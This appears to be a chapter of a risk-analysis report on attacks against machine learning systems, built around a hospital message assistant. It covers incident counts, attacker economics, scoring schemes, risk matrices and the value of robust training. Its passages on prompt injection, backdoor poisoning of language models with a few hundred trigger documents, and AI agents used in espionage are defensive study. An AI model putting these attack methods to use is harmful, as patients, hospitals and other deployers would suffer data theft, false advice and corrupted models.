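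The grades help an analyst find techniques that attackers already use, but they don't measure likelihood. One real incident is enough for the grade "realized", so a technique that a criminal used once against a shop's chatbot has the same grade as one that gangs use against banks every day. A low grade may mean that nobody has tried the technique, that victims didn't report it, or that it is new.

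The evidence behind the grades is thin. The September 2025 release, which introduced them, listed 112 techniques and sub-techniques but only 33 case studies. One case can illustrate several techniques, but some are exercises rather than real attacks. Cunningham and Dotter report that a project with 16 companies has contributed more than 20 new case studies, and that MITRE now updates the catalogue every month. An analyst who uses a grade should therefore record the date she looked it up.

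### Counting incidents

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined three public databases of AI incidents and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. But the total includes every kind of harm in which an AI system played a part, even when there was no attacker. In one case, changes to Google's search software cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. In many of the fraud cases, people used AI as a tool, for example to make fake advertisements, rather than attacking an AI system.

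Tuovinen and Halunen's 2023 search found only six cases that met their strict definition of a harmful attack. An analyst could estimate the likelihood of attacks from either this total or the larger one, and the estimates would differ by a factor of more than 1,000.

The yearly trend is also hard to interpret. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites counts from Stanford University's AI Index of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and sees in such increases a widening gap between the use of AI and the checks on it. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes three things:

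recorded incidents = systems in use × incidents per system × share that someone reports

The count rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. If the number of systems in use doubled that year and reporting stayed the same, incidents per system fell by 22%. If there were 20% more systems and journalists reported a 30% larger share of incidents, those changes would explain the whole increase:

1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56

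Counting database entries is misleading when one entry covers many cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations, because a few of them summarised data on many users. Entries grew sixfold, while recorded cases grew at least 5,000-fold.

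Many incidents never reach a database. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the reports that the companies involved had filed for investors in the United States. The companies had reported only 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%. This isn't a general reporting rate, since companies need only disclose what matters to investors, and they may have informed customers or a regulator privately. But the databases already contained these incidents, mostly because of press coverage, and companies have even less reason to publicise an incident that no journalist has discovered.

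The databases also over-represent large companies in English-speaking countries. Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the 1,901 incidents, so a theft of records from a small hospital could easily be missing. Reporting laws have done little to fill the gap so far. According to Mengesha and colleagues, only the EU, California and New York had passed laws requiring reports of AI incidents by May 2026, and none of those laws requires the authorities to publish the reports.

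Mengesha and colleagues recommend that, before counting anything, analysts define who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts, and over what period. The hospital's analyst might ask how many thefts of records happen in a year among hospital message assistants that accept attachments from patients. Recorded cases then give a minimum for that number. If the plausible answers differ by a factor of more than 100, Mengesha and colleagues advise giving no estimate. The hospital still has to decide what to protect, but the analyst can mark that likelihood as unknown instead of inventing a precise figure.

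### What a quiet record proves

Suppose the analyst finds no recorded theft through any assistant like the hospital's. The strength of this evidence depends on how many such systems have run, and for how long. One system running for one year is a system-year, so 500 hospitals that have each run one system for two years have 1,000 system-years between them.

If successful attacks happen independently at an average rate of r per system-year, the chance of seeing none in n system-years is:

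e^(−r × n)

This chance falls to 5% when r × n equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. The 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore:

r ≈ 3 / n

If no successful attack is recorded in 1,000 system-years, the true rate could still be as high as 0.003 a year. That is one successful attack every 333 years at a single hospital, or three a year among 1,000 hospitals. This figure is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the true rate may be far lower. One recorded attack in the same period would raise the limit to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of system-years, or 0.0047 a year.

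The hospital's own experience is much weaker evidence. After one year without a successful attack, the upper limit on the rate is three successful attacks a year, which rules out almost none of the rates that people were worried about.

The calculation assumes that someone would have noticed and reported any attack. If only one attack in five becomes known, 1,000 system-years count as only 200, and the limit rises to 0.015. The calculation also assumes that the systems are independent, but many hospitals may rent the same language model. An attack that works on one of their assistants may work on all of them, so dozens of thefts might occur in one week after 1,000 system-years without any.

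Most importantly, the limit applies only while the attackers stay the same. A record from a period when few criminals had heard of prompt injection is weak evidence about a period when instructions for it are easy to find. If attackers make three times as many attempts and the same fraction succeed, the limit triples.

The hospital can collect better evidence by checking its own messages. Raff and colleagues recommend that organisations examine a random sample of a model's results, because this gives an upper limit on the share that could be attacks. If a nurse checks 600 random messages and finds no attempt to manipulate the assistant, the same rule gives a limit of 3/600, or 0.5%. The assistant handles 438,000 messages a year, so there could still be up to 2,190 attempts. A sample of 6,000 with no attempts would reduce that to 219. These limits hold only if the nurse can recognise an attempt.

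### The attacker's profit

An attacker who wants money can compare the possible ways of getting it:

expected profit = chance of success × prize − cost

Suppose that a gang could sell an insurer's customer records for $50,000. It could manipulate the insurer's model or steal an employee's password. All the figures are invented:

| Route | Chance of success | Cost | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
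| Manipulate the model | 30% | $12,000 | $3,000 |
| Steal a password | 10% | $500 | $4,500 |
| Manipulate the model after the cost falls | 30% | $4,000 | $11,000 |

At first the gang does better with the password, although that attempt is only a third as likely to succeed. The model attack becomes the better choice when its price falls to $4,000. The break-even price is $10,500, at which either attack earns the gang $4,500. An insurer that has never suffered a model attack could therefore see its first one soon after the price drops, even though its model is no easier to fool than before.

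More valuable records can have the same effect, because an attacker can afford to pay more for a higher chance of success. At the original costs, the routes are equally profitable when the records are worth $57,500, and above that the gang should prefer the model.

The table assumes that the gang gets only one attempt. If it can keep trying until it succeeds, and pays the full cost each time, it will need an average of ten attempts at a password, which cost $5,000 and leave a profit of $45,000. Even at the lower price, the model attack would cost an average of $13,333 per success and leave $36,667. The password is then the better choice again, so the analyst has to ask whether anyone would notice the first few failures and stop the gang.

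However, a gang may be able to reuse its work on a model, whereas a stolen password usually opens only one company's files. Much of the $12,000 might pay for finding a trick that works. If ten insurers rent the same model, the cost per insurer falls to $1,200 and the expected profit per insurer rises to $13,800.

An attacker also spends time and risks prison. These are hard to value in money, and someone who wants revenge may ignore them. A gang that thinks its chance of success is 30% when it is really 3% may launch an attack that loses money on average, and the insurer still has to deal with it.

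The analyst can't tell from a positive profit how many people will try an attack, because they first have to think of it and have the skills for it. But she can use the profit to adjust an estimate from the records. If a record with no attacks gives an upper limit of 0.003 attacks a year, and the attack has just become the cheapest way to make a large gain, an estimate near the limit, or even above it, is more sensible than one near zero.

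### Attackers who don't know the model

An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on what they know. Raff and colleagues cite a success rate of 100% for attackers who have full knowledge of a model, and 33% or less for those whose knowledge is imperfect. These figures come from an experiment in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021).

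Richards and colleagues imagined an attacker who can't send test inputs to the target model or see how it responds. He trains his own model, alters images until they fool it, and hopes they also fool the target. For example, a person seeking drugs might want to deceive a hospital model that judges patients' pain from their faces, but would have no way to practise on it. The experiment varied how much training data the attacker's model and the target shared, and how many categories they had in common.

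More shared data usually helped the attacker on some collections of images but tended to make the attack less successful on another. One combination reached 35%, so 33% isn't a firm upper limit. These figures are drops in the target's accuracy, in percentage points. A model that classified only 60% of images correctly before the attack can't lose more than 60 points, so comparing the result with 100% may exaggerate the value of full knowledge.

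This unpredictability may discourage an attacker as much as the low average does, because someone with only one chance has to allow for a bad run and may decide that the attack isn't worth preparing. Results varied most between repeated runs when the two models had few categories in common. But Richards and colleagues also devised a version that gave steadier results, so that an attacker could estimate the minimum chance of success in advance.

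In the insurer example, if full knowledge raised the gang's chance of success from 30% to 100%, its expected profit would rise from $3,000 to $38,000. The gang could therefore offer an employee up to $35,000 for the information, although someone with that much access could probably sell the customer records directly.

Image attacks are a poor guide to prompt injection, which takes little knowledge of the model. In the medical experiment by Lee and colleagues, injected text worked in 94% of dialogues with commercial models whose parameters the researchers could not see. Attackers have defeated most published defences against prompt injection by adapting their methods to each one. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020) warns more generally that such attackers may get around any single published defence. Analysts should therefore be wary of a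 low success rate if the testers never changed their attack after it failed.

### The price of poisoning

In 2023, Raff and colleagues put the chance of a poisoning attack at roughly zero. They argued that poisoning often fails in thorough tests, and that an attacker who had to alter a large amount of data could use the time better elsewhere. The rating was their own judgement, and later work has weakened their argument about the amount of data.

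In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that someone could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two popular training datasets for $60. Many large image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, and each developer downloads the images separately. Some of the domain names in those addresses have expired, so a stranger can buy them and supply different images.

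One of the collections, LAION-400M, has about 408 million images, so 0.01% of it is about 40,800 images. In a simulated attack on a model trained on that collection, the researchers replaced only 1,000. The model then gave a particular image the wrong label they had chosen in 60% of trials. When they tried to make a safety filter reject a harmless image, they succeeded more than 90% of the time.

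A targeted attack would cost more than the $60. The attacker can't change the captions, so he needs images whose existing captions suit his purpose. For the simulation, the researchers chose images on websites that would have cost up to $1,000 in total. An attacker would also have to train models to test his method, and then wait for a developer to download the altered images.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already carried out this attack and found none. They checked a few thousand of the roughly 4.2 million websites in LAION-400M that hosted at least one changed image. Even if a random sample of 3,000 showed no sign of an attack, 0.1% of the websites, or 4,200, could still have been used in one. The search is good evidence that such attacks were not widespread, but it can't rule out a single careful one. Since the researchers warned the maintainers, six collections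 have added checks that can reveal a changed image, which should make the attack harder wherever developers use them.

The main change for language models came in October 2025, when Souly, Rando and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every model size they tested. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make larger models harder to poison.

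The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text for the largest model. One earlier experiment had used 0.1%. For the largest model, 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length. An attacker who can write 250 documents a week would need about 12 years to write them.

Souly and colleagues caution that a more complicated behaviour might need more documents than producing gibberish, which is easy to measure but of little use to most criminals. They didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the realistic further training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In a smaller experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor. As in the experiment with medical falsehoods, the researchers put the documents straight into the training data. An outsider would need to publish about 1,000 documents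 if developers collected and kept only one in four.

Another of their experiments is closer to the hospital's monthly training. They further trained an existing model on data that included harmful requests with a trigger phrase, each followed by a compliant answer. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of these examples, even when the number of harmless ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000. The hospital therefore can't assume that its 36,000 messages a month will cancel the effect of a few hundred bad ones. But the researchers wrote both the requests and the answers, whereas a patient writes only the message, and staff can correct the assistant's reply before it enters the training data.

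These results are a good reason to raise an estimate of "roughly zero" for poisoning, but not to the level of prompt injection, because the poisoner has to wait months to find out whether the attack worked and may still have no way to profit from it.

### AI as the attacker's assistant

Attackers can now use AI to do some of their work. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account on how much the model seemed to help and how much damage might follow. The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

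People mostly used the model to prepare for attacks. In 69% of the accounts, they used it to develop tools, mainly malicious software, while in only 6.5% they used it to move through a network they had already entered. A few went much further, such as the attackers in an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, who had an AI agent carry out many stages of the operation by itself. Technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of an account's score, which suggests that less skilled people can also get dangerous help.

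The rise from 33% to 56% doesn't mean that attacks became 1.7 times as likely. The accounts come from one company, which included only those with enough detail to classify. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. Their score measures how worrying an account is, not whether its owner succeeded. *The Watchtower Imperative* also cites an 89% yearly rise in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries", which the security firm CrowdStrike observed. Neither figure counts attacks on machine learning models, and most of these attackers were presumably targeting ordinary computers.

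Cheaper labour could still change which route an attacker prefers. Suppose AI halves the gang's costs for both attacks on the insurer. The password attack now costs $250 and earns an expected $4,750, while the original model attack costs $6,000 and earns $9,000. The gang switches to the model attack because it needed more labour to begin with, so halving its cost saves more money. The result would be different if AI mainly improved password theft. Records of banned accounts suggest that much of the help so far has gone to conventional attacks.

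An attempt to manipulate the hospital's assistant may already take only an afternoon to write. AI would save the attacker little money, but it could let him try many more versions. If each version has an independent 0.3% chance of working, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 1,000 versions will work. He would have to send them slowly, or from many accounts, to keep the staff from noticing.

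## Ranking the threats

Once the analyst has a likelihood and a loss for each threat, she can multiply them to get the expected loss and rank the threats by it. Many organisations instead use a scoring method, in which analysts give ratings such as "high" or "4 out of 5". This is often quicker, but the main scoring methods for attacks on machine learning don't measure expected loss, so they can rank the same threats differently.

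### The hospital's ranking by expected loss

Before ranking the hospital's five threats, the analyst shows her loss estimates to colleagues. The security staff think that a quiet attack could go on for most of a year before anyone noticed, which greatly raises two of the losses. The finance department values a statistical life at $13 million, a little below the $14.2 million she used before. The revised figures are invented, like the earlier ones:

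| Harm | What changes | New loss |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen records | The gang takes 200 records a day for 280 days, not ten: $200,000 + (56,000 × $50) | $3 million |
| Prescription fraud | Fraudsters mostly want slimming drugs, which seldom kill, and each case takes eight hours of staff time: $1,200 + $800 | $2,000 |
| False advice to patients | False replies continue for 11 times as long, so 165 people buy the cure: $858,000 for 0.066 expected deaths, plus $60,000 | About $900,000 |
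| Urgent message ranked low | The event is now one death, not one attack | $13 million |
| Outage | $20,000 as before, $31,000 for 0.0024 expected deaths and $9,000 for an outside security firm | $60,000 |

The analyst had estimated that one attack on the queue causes 0.02 expected deaths. If such an attack happens once in ten years, the hospital can expect 0.002 deaths a year from it. The other costs come to only $600 a year, so she ignores them. Her likelihoods, also invented, give this ranking:

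| Rank | Harm | Likelihood a year | Loss per event | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stolen records | 0.10 | $3 million | $300,000 |
| 2 | False advice to patients | 0.05 | $900,000 | $45,000 |
| 3 | Prescription fraud | 20 | $2,000 | $40,000 |
| 4 | Outage | 0.5 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| 5 | Urgent message ranked low (one death) | 0.002 | $13 million | $26,000 |

Stolen records would still rank first even if the analyst had overestimated the expected loss from them sixfold. The order of the other four threats is much less reliable, because the largest expected loss among them is only 1.7 times the smallest, and every estimate could be wrong by more than that.

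Suppose the wording that moves a message to the top of the queue spreads online, and attacks using it increase from one every ten years to one a year. The likelihood of a death rises to 0.02 and the expected loss to $260,000, which moves the threat from last place to second. Even without more attacks, the threat's rank is uncertain. The analyst earlier estimated that 0.5% to 8% of late treatments prove fatal, which gives an expected loss between $6,500 and $104,000. The higher figure would also put the threat second, so she should record its rank as "second to fifth".

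### Breier's weighted sums

Breier and colleagues rate an organisation's defences rather than the threats to it. The assessor gives each defence a score from 0 to 5 for how much it contributes to confidentiality, integrity or availability, and another from 0 to 5 for how relevant it is to a particular asset, such as a database. She then rates how well the organisation has put the defence in place, from 0 to 1. The asset's protection is a weighted average:

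protection = Σ(contribution × relevance × quality) / Σ(contribution × relevance)

In the paper's example, two defences help to keep one asset confidential. The first, which might be secure data storage, has a weight of 2 × 2 = 4. The second, which might be training that makes the model harder to manipulate, has a weight of 4 × 5 = 20. If the organisation has the first fully in place and the second half in place, protection is:

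(4 × 1 + 20 × 0.5) / 24 = 58%

The assessor does this separately for defences that prevent an attack and those that help after one. She then weights each asset's result by the asset's value, which she has rated from 1 to 100, to get a total for the organisation.

The formula has no term for how often attacks happen. If the hospital gave its model a high value, poor protection for the model would lower the total, even though the analyst has already concluded that nobody has much reason to steal it. Breier and colleagues also leave legal fines out of the calculation, but warn that organisations need to consider them.

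Breier and colleagues want organisations to be ready for attacks that nobody has invented yet. Leaving out likelihood helps with this, because an assessor can find a missing backup without predicting who will attack. The assessment is useful for inspecting defences, but the hospital can't use it to decide whether to worry more about fraud or false advice.

### Experts' severity scores

*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to ranking attacks. Eight experts compared the features of attacks two at a time. For example, they judged whether an attacker would find it harder to get data similar to the training set or to tamper with what a sensor records, and by how much.

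The researchers turned these comparisons into weights. If an expert thinks that feature A matters three times as much as B, and B twice as much as C, then A should matter six times as much as C, and the weights are 6, 2 and 1. Experts whose answers were too inconsistent had to revise them. Agreement between the experts was 0.75 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. An attack's severity is a weighted average of its features, on a scale similar to the ten-point one that security specialists use for ordinary software flaws.

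The experts gave most weight to what the attacker needs to have and know, and less to the attack's impact and success rate. Copying a model by sending it queries scored 8.0, and evasion by an attacker who sees only the model's decisions scored 7.9. Poisoning by an attacker with full knowledge of the system scored 5.6, despite its possible impact, because the attacker must be able to write to the training data.

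These scores would mislead the hospital. Model theft ranks highest, though the analyst dropped it because it lacked a motive. Poisoning scores low because of an obstacle that hardly exists at the hospital, where any patient can send messages that may enter the monthly training data. "Impact" here means tampering, denial of service or disclosure, so the score leaves out what patients would lose.

Severity also rises when an attack is easy, so an analyst who multiplied it by her own estimate of likelihood would count the attack's ease twice. And even if eight experts agree, they could all be wrong about what attackers find difficult.

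Bitton and colleagues also added attacks on models to a program that maps the routes an intruder could take through a network. The map could help an analyst notice, for example, that a stolen password gives access to the training files. It is probably more useful to the hospital than the general scores because it describes a particular system.

### FRAME

*FRAME* adapts its scores to each system. The owner fills in a questionnaire about the system and one chosen attacker, such as a customer or an employee. For each attack, the method then calculates:

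likelihood score = feasibility × published success rate

risk score = 10 × likelihood score × impact

The method first estimates feasibility by multiplying the owner's answers, each scored between 0 and 1, to questions about whether the attacker has what he needs. For example, if he can easily change inputs (0.8) but gets limited feedback (0.5), the product is 0.4. The method takes the success rate from a collection of academic papers, giving more weight to experiments that resemble the owner's system. If the attack can be digital or physical, it combines the two likelihood scores as if they were independent.

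One of the six systems in the trial ranks customer reviews on a shopping site, and the attacker chosen for it poses as a buyer. The highest-scoring attack, at 5.984, was to keep submitting versions of a review and watch where each appears on the page. Slowing the system down scored 2.849, and copying the model scored 2.682. This order is sensible for a site whose business depends on honest reviews, and it reflects facts about access that the general severity scores don't include.

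However, the feasibility scores are only relative. The method takes the logarithm of each product and rescales the results so that the easiest attack gets 1 and the hardest gets 0. Products of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.0005 become 1, 0.67 and 0. If better security made all three attacks ten times harder, the converted scores would hardly change. An owner can therefore use the method to compare attacks on one system, but not to decide whether the system is safe enough or at more risk than another system.

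The published success rates are not fully reliable, because ChatGPT extracted them from the papers and a manual check of 50 records found an average accuracy of 0.8. More than half of the papers concern computer vision, so there is less evidence for a system that reads text.

Impact is the owner's rating of technical effects. At the hospital, false advice, prescription fraud and a low ranking would all count as wrong outputs for inputs the attacker chose, so they would share one impact rating, although their losses range from $2,000 to $13 million. (The printed formula for combining several impacts seems to lack a "1 −" at the start. It combines impacts of 0.8 and 0.5 to 0.1, but the text says the total should increase with each impact.)

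The researchers tested the rankings by asking the people who work on each system whether they agreed with the top five attacks. Three experts then discussed the results as a group and gave the method an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy. They had already seen the rankings, which makes agreement more likely. A stronger test would have asked them for their own rankings first. Even that test would only compare one set of judgements with another. Nobody compared the scores with losses from real attacks.

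### OWASP's score for agents

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, is developing a score for flaws in AI agents. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced version 0.8 in March, and the security company Spektion described this as the version still in use in mid-2026. It starts from CVSS, the standard ten-point severity score for software flaws, and adds something for what the agent can do:

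score = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × factors / 10 × threat) × mitigation

"Factors" is the sum of ten ratings, each 0, 0.5 or 1. They cover such things as whether the agent acts without approval, which tools it can use, and whether it keeps memories or can change its own code. "Threat" is 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if someone has published a working demonstration, and 0.5 if no attack is known. "Mitigation" ranges from 1 for weak defences to 0.67 for strong ones.

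Suppose that the hospital's assistant has a flaw with a CVSS score of 7.0, and that its factors add up to 4. If researchers have demonstrated an attack and the defences are weak, the score is:

(7.0 + 3.0 × 0.4 × 0.97) × 1 = 8.2

Likelihood has little effect on this result. The score would still be 8.2 if criminals used the flaw every day, and it would fall only to 7.6 if nobody had ever found a way to use it. Both scores count as "high". Even the strongest defences can't reduce the score by more than a third. A measure that stopped 99% of otherwise successful attacks would cut the expected loss by 99%, but would lower the score only from 8.2 to 5.5. OWASP calls this limit provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report their results.

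OWASP warns that its scores show rank order but not the size of the differences, so users shouldn't average them or treat 9.7 as worse than 9.4. It advises them to go by the bands "low", "medium", "high" and "critical" instead. But it says the 0.4-point difference between 6.8 and 7.2 does matter, because it crosses from "medium" to "high". By that rule, the larger difference between 7.2 and 8.9 doesn't matter, because both scores are "high".

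OWASP also publishes a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), practitioners' votes count for 75% of the new ranking, and records of 6,639 incidents count for the rest. Misinformation rose two places because it was common in the records, although voters had put it near the bottom. Prompt injection stayed first despite few recorded incidents, which OWASP attributes to companies' efforts to block it. That may be right, but few attempts or poor reporting would also lead to few recorded incidents. The hospital can use a general ranking as a reminder to consider prompt injection, but the ranking contains no information about the hospital's losses.

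### Risk matrices

The commonest way to rank risks of any kind is a matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Many users number the bands and multiply them. The hospital could use five tenfold bands for each:

| Band | Likelihood a year | Loss per event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.01 | Under $10,000 |
| 2 | 0.01 to under 0.1 | $10,000 to under $100,000 |
| 3 | 0.1 to under 1 | $100,000 to under $1 million |
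| 4 | 1 to 10 | $1 million to $10 million |
| 5 | Over 10 | Over $10 million |

Here are the same five threats in the matrix:

| Harm | Likelihood band | Loss band | Product | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen records | 3 | 4 | 12 | $300,000 |
| False advice to patients | 2 | 3 | 6 | $45,000 |
| Outage | 3 | 2 | 6 | $30,000 |
| Prescription fraud | 5 | 1 | 5 | $40,000 |
| Urgent message ranked low | 1 | 5 | 5 | $26,000 |

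The outage now outranks prescription fraud, even though the fraud costs $10,000 a year more. The matrix also makes stolen records look only twice as serious as an outage, although their expected loss is ten times as large. The likelihood of a death could rise almost fivefold, from 0.002 to 0.0099, without changing its product of 5, but a further rise of just 0.0001, to 0.01, would double the product to 10.

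Cox (2008) is the best-known critic of risk matrices. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, he observes that little research has rigorously tested whether they improve decisions. He also shows that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. One reason is that very different risks get the same rating, which he calls range compression. In the hospital's matrix, for example, a threat in likelihood band 3 and loss band 2 could cost from $1,000 to almost $100,000 a year.

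A matrix can do worse than a random ranking when the likelier threats are also the less harmful ones, as Eight to Late (2009), a blog on risk and project management, explains. For example, a simple matrix might rate a threat "low" if its likelihood is below 0.5 and its loss is below $500,000, and "medium" if only one of them is below its threshold. A threat with a likelihood of 0.375 and a loss of $375,000 is then "low", with an expected loss of $140,625 a year, while a threat with a likelihood of 0.65 and a loss of $100,000 is "medium", with an expected loss of $65,000 a year. If the likelihood and the loss in millions of dollars add up to 0.75 for every threat on the list, every "low" threat has a higher expected loss than every "medium" one. The matrix gets all of those comparisons wrong, whereas a random ranking would get half of them right on average.

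Attacks often follow this pattern, since small frauds are common and disasters are rare. The hospital's list nearly fits it, yet the matrix still orders seven of the ten pairs of threats correctly, ties two and reverses one. Cox's worst case is therefore a danger but not the usual result, at least when one threat is much larger than the rest.

Multiplying the band numbers is a separate mistake, because they show only order, as the ISO severity classes for injuries do. Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk software, cites guidance from the UK's aviation regulator in which the numbers imply that a "remote" and "hazardous" event is twice as risky as an "improbable" and "major" one, although nobody measured that ratio.

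Adding is better than multiplying if every band is tenfold, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The hospital's sums are 7 for stolen records, 6 for fraud and the death, and 5 for false advice and the outage. This puts fraud back above the outage, but it also puts the death above false advice, which has the larger expected loss. (The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, adds ranks from 0 to 3 in a draft system for rating jailbreaks, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.)

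People also use the bands unevenly. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) cites an analysis in which 75% of answers on a five-point scale were 3 or 4, which makes it hard to tell threats apart. The petroleum industry magazine JPT describes a review of 30 papers that recommended and used matrices, and lists this tendency and range compression among the known deficiencies.

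Supporters of matrices reply that Cox's criticisms are partly about badly defined categories. The UK's National Risk Register has used likelihood bands with stated probabilities, each five times the one below. Stated probabilities help because people interpret words such as "likely" very differently, but they don't prevent range compression. The hospital's matrix puts two threats in the wrong order even though all its bands have exact limits.

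Matrices are also quick to use in a meeting and easy to read. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), which supports Cox, acknowledges that people value matrices most when they have little or no data. An exact figure for expected loss would then be largely guesswork too. At the hospital, reversing the order of fraud and the outage matters little because the estimates are too rough to separate $40,000 from $30,000.

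This is the most persuasive reply, but it doesn't justify the scores. Anyone who can place a threat in a band has already estimated a range for its likelihood and its loss. She can multiply the low ends together and the high ends together and write "$1,000 to $100,000 a year", which takes no more data and shows how uncertain the answer is. The matrix can still be useful as a picture in meetings, as long as the hospital ranks the threats by the dollar ranges.

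### Limits for deaths and very large losses

Even when expected losses are accurate, ranking threats by them gives a 0.002 yearly chance of a death the same weight as a yearly bill for $26,000. A hospital may reasonably weigh the two differently. It can set a limit on expected deaths and require a review of any set of threats that exceeds it, regardless of how those threats rank in dollars.

Suppose that the hospital's board accepts no more than 0.005 expected deaths a year from attacks on the assistant, or one in 200 years. The analyst multiplies the expected deaths from each event by its likelihood:

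| Harm | Calculation | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| False advice to patients | 0.05 × 0.066 | 0.0033 |
| Urgent message ranked low | 0.002 × 1 | 0.0020 |
| Outage | 0.5 × 0.0024 | 0.0012 |
| **Total** | | **0.0065** |

The total is over the limit. False advice contributes the most, although only the row for urgent messages mentions a death in its name. Every row would pass a limit of 0.004 per row, so that limit would not have revealed the problem. An analyst could also get under such a limit by splitting one threat into two rows, so the limit has to apply to the total. If attacks on the queue became ten times as common, the total would rise to 0.0245, almost five times the limit.

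Under a fixed limit, an estimate of 0.0051 deaths a year could fail and one of 0.0049 pass, although no estimate is accurate enough to tell them apart. Meeting the limit might also use money that could save more lives elsewhere in the hospital, for example by paying for another night nurse. The board should therefore treat a breach as a reason to look for a remedy, and compare the remedy's cost with that of other ways to protect patients.

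A second limit can cover losses too large for the hospital to pay. The analyst had recorded $10.2 million as the loss if a gang copied the whole database of 200,000 patients. Suppose that one theft in 20 goes that far and the others cost $3 million each. The expected loss from stolen records rises only from $300,000 to $336,000:

0.1 × (95% × $3 million + 5% × $10.2 million) = $336,000

The ranking doesn't change, but the hospital now has to consider a bill it might not be able to pay. Its share of the $10.2 million is $2.2 million, made up of $200,000 in fixed costs and $10 per patient for letters and a helpline. Patients bear the rest. If the hospital can pay no more than $1 million without closing a ward, the board might accept a one-in-1,000 chance of a larger bill in any year. The chance of this theft is 0.1 × 5%, or one in 200, which is five times that limit. This check covers only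 bills, so it would include compensation to a family but not the $13 million value of a death.

Breier and colleagues let an organisation set a minimum score for each asset, so that strong protection for one asset can't make up for having none for another. But these minimums apply to the quality of the defences, so a hospital could meet them all and still exceed both of the board's limits.

The limits change the order in which the hospital should look for remedies. Stolen records stay first. False advice and low-ranked urgent messages come next, because together they account for 0.0053 of the 0.0065 expected deaths. Prescription fraud comes after both, although it costs $14,000 a year more than low-ranked urgent messages.

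## Choosing defences for the money

A defence is worth buying if it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs:

net saving = expected loss without it − expected loss with it − cost of the defence

Making a model harder to fool is often poor value for money, even though it is the obvious defence against an attack on the model. We can use a formula to tell when it is poor value.

### When a robust model pays

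Engineers usually make a model robust through adversarial training, which adds manipulated inputs to the training examples so that the model learns to handle them. The resulting model tends to make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Raff and colleagues explain that a robust model doesn't use the weak correlations that ordinary models partly rely on. These correlations improve accuracy, but an attacker can exploit them.

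Their cost model uses five quantities. A is the ordinary model's accuracy, z is the accuracy that the robust model gives up, and p is the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs c_n and an error caused by an attack costs c_a. Every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model gets attacked inputs wrong only as often as any others. The two models cost the same when:

c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a p = c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a p(1 − A + z)

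Collecting the terms for attacks on the left and those for ordinary errors on the right gives:

c_a p(A − z) = c_n(1 − p)z

The left side is what the robust model saves on attacks, and the right side is what its extra ordinary errors cost. If an attack error costs r times as much as an ordinary one, the most accuracy worth giving up is:

z = rpA / (1 − p + rp)

For a model that is 95% accurate and receives one attack in every 100 inputs, the formula gives:

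| Cost of an attack error, compared with an ordinary one | Accuracy worth giving up | Lowest acceptable accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.95 points | 94.05% |
| 10 times | 8.7 points | 86.3% |
| 100 times | 47.7 points | 47.3% |

Ordinary accuracy hardly matters in the last row because, at that ratio, attacks cause 95% of the ordinary model's losses. The decision depends heavily on r. Raff and colleagues recommend against robust models for most companies right after working through the case where r is 1, and only then concede that the two costs may differ by orders of magnitude. A bank that loses $20 to a fraudster for every $1 it loses to an honest mistake should do its own calculation before relying on that recommendation.

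### What the formula leaves out

The biggest omission is the cost of training. Raff and colleagues say that robust training can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training. If a model makes N predictions a year and robustness adds D to the yearly training bill, the net saving is:

N × c_n × [rp(A − z) − (1 − p)z] − D

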